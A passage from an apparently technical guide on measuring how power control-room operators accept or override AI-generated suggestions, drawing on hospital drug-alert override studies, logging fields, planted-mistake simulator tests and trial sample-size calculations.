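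Reviewers also disagree with each other. Kappa measures their agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. For the three reviewers in Park and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the physician had responded well. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported 0.79 to 0.97, so clear written criteria may help a good deal. A site should have two engineers judge the same cases separately before it relies on either engineer's count.

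### What moves an override rate

Override rates differ greatly with the kind of case. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts that warned physicians when a patient's genes affect how the body handles common painkillers. Physicians overrode 37% of the alerts, but the rate was 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% when the patient hadn't. Emergency physicians overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%, perhaps partly because rheumatology patients have often taken these drugs for years. A manager who compared only the two departments' override rates could easily conclude that one was careless. Override rates can differ between two control room crews for a similar reason if one crew works most of the stormy nights.

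Removing poor alerts seems to help. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and physicians there accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers judged 68% of 496 overrides by the 62 physicians with the highest override rates to be appropriate. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where physicians got 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, and physicians accepted more of them. Neither case is a controlled experiment, and the hospital's results are second-hand.

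*Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where physicians had to call a pharmacist for a password, which changed daily, before overriding an alert. They still overrode 65% of alerts, which is within the usual range, but the call ensured that they heard the pharmacist's reasons first. A control room could similarly require a second person's agreement, but only for a few high-risk suggestions, since the call takes two people's time.

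### A guide, not a match

Nearly all of these alerts came from fixed rules, so they show how professionals respond to frequent automatic warnings, not to learned models. A rule also goes wrong in the same way until somebody edits it, so a physician can learn which alerts to ignore. Retraining a learned model can make that knowledge outdated.

The easier response also differs between hospitals and control rooms. A physician has already chosen a drug when the alert appears, so overriding the alert is easier than changing the prescription. An operator who gets a suggested setpoint can simply accept it. Habit therefore raises the override rate in hospitals and probably lowers it in control rooms, where a rate near zero is more worrying than a high one. Learned alarms are closer to the hospital case, as the sepsis alerts showed.

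The hospital studies' measurement methods carry over best to control rooms. These studies give good reason to track what happens after an operator accepts or overrides a recommendation, to compare similar cases, and to review some accepted recommendations as well as the overridden ones.

### What to log

The hospitals could review their overrides only because the patients' records showed what the physician had known at the time. In Wilden's October 2026 report, an expert said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, which suggests that most control rooms couldn't review overrides this way. The table shows what a log entry for the suggestion at Birch would need to include.

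| Field | Example entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Raise the gas unit from 210 to 250 MW by 17:30 | Judging whether the suggestion was right |
| Inputs | Flows, outages and demand forecast as the tool received them | Repeating the calculation |
| Version | Line relief 2.1 | Keeping each version's record separate |
| Label shown | "Learned", 70%, out-of-range warning on | Knowing what the operator saw |
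| Response | Changed to 240 MW, not moved again by 18:30 | Counting what the operator really did |
| Time | Shown 17:10:05, line flows opened 17:10:40, answered 17:12:10 | Telling a check from a reflex |
| Reason | "Keep reserve for the peak" | Finding what the tool lacks |
| Outcome | 393 MW at 17:30; 385 with the suggestion, 415 with no action | Judging the operator's choice against the alternatives |

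Regulators have started to ask for some of the information this measurement needs. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of all their uses of AI, along with their AI policies, within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. An inventory shows that a tool exists, but not what it read at a given moment. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), from Britain's energy regulator, comes closer. It treats auditability as an operational requirement and asks that engineers be given each output's rationale and uncertainty, though its examples concern classifying equipment rather than control rooms.

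The version is the field most likely to be wrong. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor can update a model, and so change how a tool behaves, without touching the baseline that utilities keep under the grid security standard CIP-010. The utility's own change process may therefore miss the update. A site can check for such updates by sending the tool the same 20 test cases every night. If an answer changes, engineers should assume they have a new version and ask the vendor.

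Operators' reasons are useful, but giving them easily becomes a formality. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that no reason was given for 37.7% of 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons that Poly and colleagues collected. A reviewer can at least test that reason by checking whether the monitoring happened. Requiring a reason only for overrides also gives operators another incentive to press "accept". It would be fairer to ask after every override that matters and after a small random sample of acceptances.

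An October 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, points out that an override does not necessarily mean fatigue or unsafe care, and advises managers to track how many alerts staff get, how fast they respond, why they override and what happens next. Researchers most often leave out what happens next. Only five of Poly and colleagues' 23 studies looked at harm to patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which searched for trials and similar studies up to the end of 2024, found only eight that qualified.

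### Planting wrong suggestions in a simulator

A good tool makes so few mistakes that it can take a long time to log enough of them to measure whether operators override when they should. In a simulator, engineers can insert suggestions they know to be wrong, which avoids later disputes about which ones were.

The planted mistakes should differ in what the operator could have noticed. For some, evidence on another screen should contradict the suggestion, because accepting one of these is automation bias. For others, an out-of-range warning should be the only clue. In a few cases the tool should miss a problem altogether, since none of the remedies Skitka tried helped with those failures. Engineers should also include some correct suggestions that look odd, because otherwise an operator who rejects anything unusual will seem to have perfect judgement.

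The simulator can record which screens the operator opened before answering. An operator who opened the line-flow screen and still accepted a bad setpoint may need a clearer display, while one who never opened it has stopped checking.

Small tests give rough estimates, so a team that catches 15 of 20 planted mistakes could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The measured rate is also probably higher than it would be in live work, because the test contains more frequent mistakes and operators know they are being watched. These tests are better for comparing two displays, or one crew before and after a briefing, than for predicting how operators will perform on an ordinary night.

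Airport security tests screeners during live work by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Planting wrong recommendations in a working control room would be much riskier. Software could block a planted setpoint if the operator accepted it, but it couldn't undo a phone call to a power station or recover time taken from a real problem.

### Why a trust questionnaire won't do instead

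Many studies use questionnaires because they are quick and don't require researchers to show people wrong suggestions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six experiments and surveys that met its criteria on how people adjust their trust in AI advice when something is at stake. Most measured trust as an attitude or an intention to use the system. Only one deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, and their reliance fell less than their trust ratings did. None formally checked whether reliance tracked how well the system performed.

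There are only six studies, and some were about chatbots used by the public. But the result fits the labelling experiments, in which radiologists thought less of the AI's advice and followed it anyway.

The mismatch was in the opposite direction at the hospital with the 88% override rate, where 88% of survey respondents called the alerts moderately to very useful.

A better question is "Of the last 100 suggestions made with a line out of service, how many were right?", because engineers can check the answer against the record. Operators' decisions to accept or reject suggestions also need to be checked against the record. The tool in the earlier example is right 94% of the time in ordinary conditions and 38% of the time with a line out. Operators who accept 90% of its suggestions in both conditions are badly calibrated, even if their trust scores are moderate and their estimates are accurate.

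Questionnaires and interviews remain the best way to find out why people behave as they do. Wenskovitch and colleagues had their operator rate several aspects of trust, such as how reliable and understandable the tool seemed, but his complaints showed more clearly what needed fixing.

### How long a trial of a label takes

Suppose that operators accept 30% of wrong suggestions without a label, and a site hopes that a label will cut this to 20%. With an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 290 wrong suggestions:

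n = 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection, the bracketed term measures the variability of the two groups' decisions, and 0.1 is the difference the site wants to detect.

If each group gets 20 wrong suggestions a month, the trial takes over 14 months. If both groups are in one control room and share those 20, it takes more than two years, or 48 years if the tool makes only one wrong suggestion a month. Larger effects take less time to detect, and a fall from 30% to 10% needs only about 59 wrong suggestions per group.

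The trial also has to count the right suggestions that operators reject. At 180 right suggestions a month, each group would see about 2,600 over the 14 months, enough to detect a rise in rejections from 5% to 7%. A label that had both effects would prevent two wrong acceptances a month and cause 3.6 wrong rejections. With the dollar figures used for Teams A and B, it would save $6,000 a month and cost $3,600. The label would be worth having, though it could easily lose money with a tool whose mistakes cost less.

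Those numbers assume that every decision is independent, but one careful operator makes many careful decisions. For k operators who each make m decisions, the data are worth only about

k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent decisions, where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between operators. If ρ is 5%, a trial with 20 operators in each group needs about 50 wrong suggestions per operator, or 1,000 per group instead of 290. With ten operators in each group, the formula never gives more than 200, however long the trial runs, because more data on the same ten people doesn't show how other operators would behave.

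Simulators make this more manageable. With ten planted mistakes per operator, each group would need about 42 operators, which several utilities could supply together.

### When the same people decide again and again

The site could have each operator work both with and without the label, so that differences between operators cancel out. But people carry over what they learned in one condition to the other. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of decision aids dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use.

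Researchers have split the effect of an aid into parts, and the effect of a label can be split the same way. As an invented example, suppose that after six months, operators who have never had the label catch 70% of wrong suggestions. Those seeing it for the first time catch 85%, those who have had it all along catch 74%, and those who have just lost it catch 66%.

- The immediate effect is the gain on first seeing the label, 15 points.
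- The habituation effect is the difference between long use and first use, a loss of 11 points.
- The global effect is the sum of the two, 4 points, and is what a site gets if it keeps the label.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the label with those who never had it, a loss of 4 points.

A one-day experiment would show only the 15 points. Wang and Baiocchi recommend regular training when an early gain fades, or showing the aid only where it helps most. They also advise interviewing operators, because the figures look the same whether operators have started to follow the tool blindly or to ignore it. If an aid does harm at first and helps later, operators should get through the learning period in training, or designers should make the display easier to learn.

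Switching the label on and off at random for each suggestion gives a quick answer, but a biased one if exposure changes behaviour. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people agree with a tool more often as they use it more. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, and that it raises agreement by 10 points at once and by another 20 after long use. Permanent use would then raise correct decisions by 24 points, but a long trial that showed the tool on a random half of decisions would measure a gain of 16. In a trial of labels, operators may also mistake the unlabelled suggestions for measurements.

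An alternative design, the stepped double wedge, gives some people the aid throughout and others no aid at all. Of the rest, some start without the aid and gain it at different times, while others start with it and lose it at different times. Comparing these groups month by month gives all four effects. A six-month version needs at least 12 operators, one on each schedule, but 12 is too few for firm conclusions. In simulations of growing automation bias, the design needed more than about 175 people to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little.

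No single control room has enough operators for this trial. Crews also talk at handover, so a crew without the label soon hears about it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to one schedule in such cases. Their method also assumes that nobody retrains the model during the trial, so the vendor would have to agree to leave it unchanged for a year or more. A utility working alone would learn more by running a simulator comparison first, then introducing the label to one more crew each month and checking the log to see whether early changes last.

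### Signs of failure

Before blaming the operators, a manager should check that the tool works as its designers intended. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that reminded physicians to check a new patient's medicines, but also fired when they opened the record before the pharmacists had finished their part. Training physicians to take the alert seriously would have wasted time.

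| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any overrides, and answers within seconds | Operators accept by habit | Run a planted-mistake test, then ask for fewer checks and insist on those |
| Nearly every alarm overridden for the same reason | A faulty trigger or a threshold set too low | Fix the alarm, or move it to the advisory list |
| Overrides jump after an update | The new version is worse, or operators don't know what changed | Run both versions on the same past cases; go back to the old one if the new one is worse |
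| Operators accept and then reverse the action | The screen offers no quick way to take over | Add a separate button for manual control |
| Acceptance stays the same with the out-of-range warning on | Operators miss the warning, or it is often false | Check the warning against outcomes before changing its wording |
| Operators catch mistakes in labelled outputs but miss them in unlabelled ones | The label has drawn attention away | Plant failures in unlabelled outputs; remove labels that prompt no action |
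| Most reasons are blank or "other" | The log asks too often | Ask about fewer cases, and let operators answer in their own words |
| Operators do worse without the tool than before it arrived | Lost practice | Schedule more shifts without the tool |

Some of these signs appear by chance. A team that overrides 10% of 200 suggestions a month will usually record between 12 and 28 overrides even if nothing has changed, so a rise from 20 to 26 doesn't justify a meeting. If the count reaches 35, a meeting is justified, and the first step is to read the 35 log entries.
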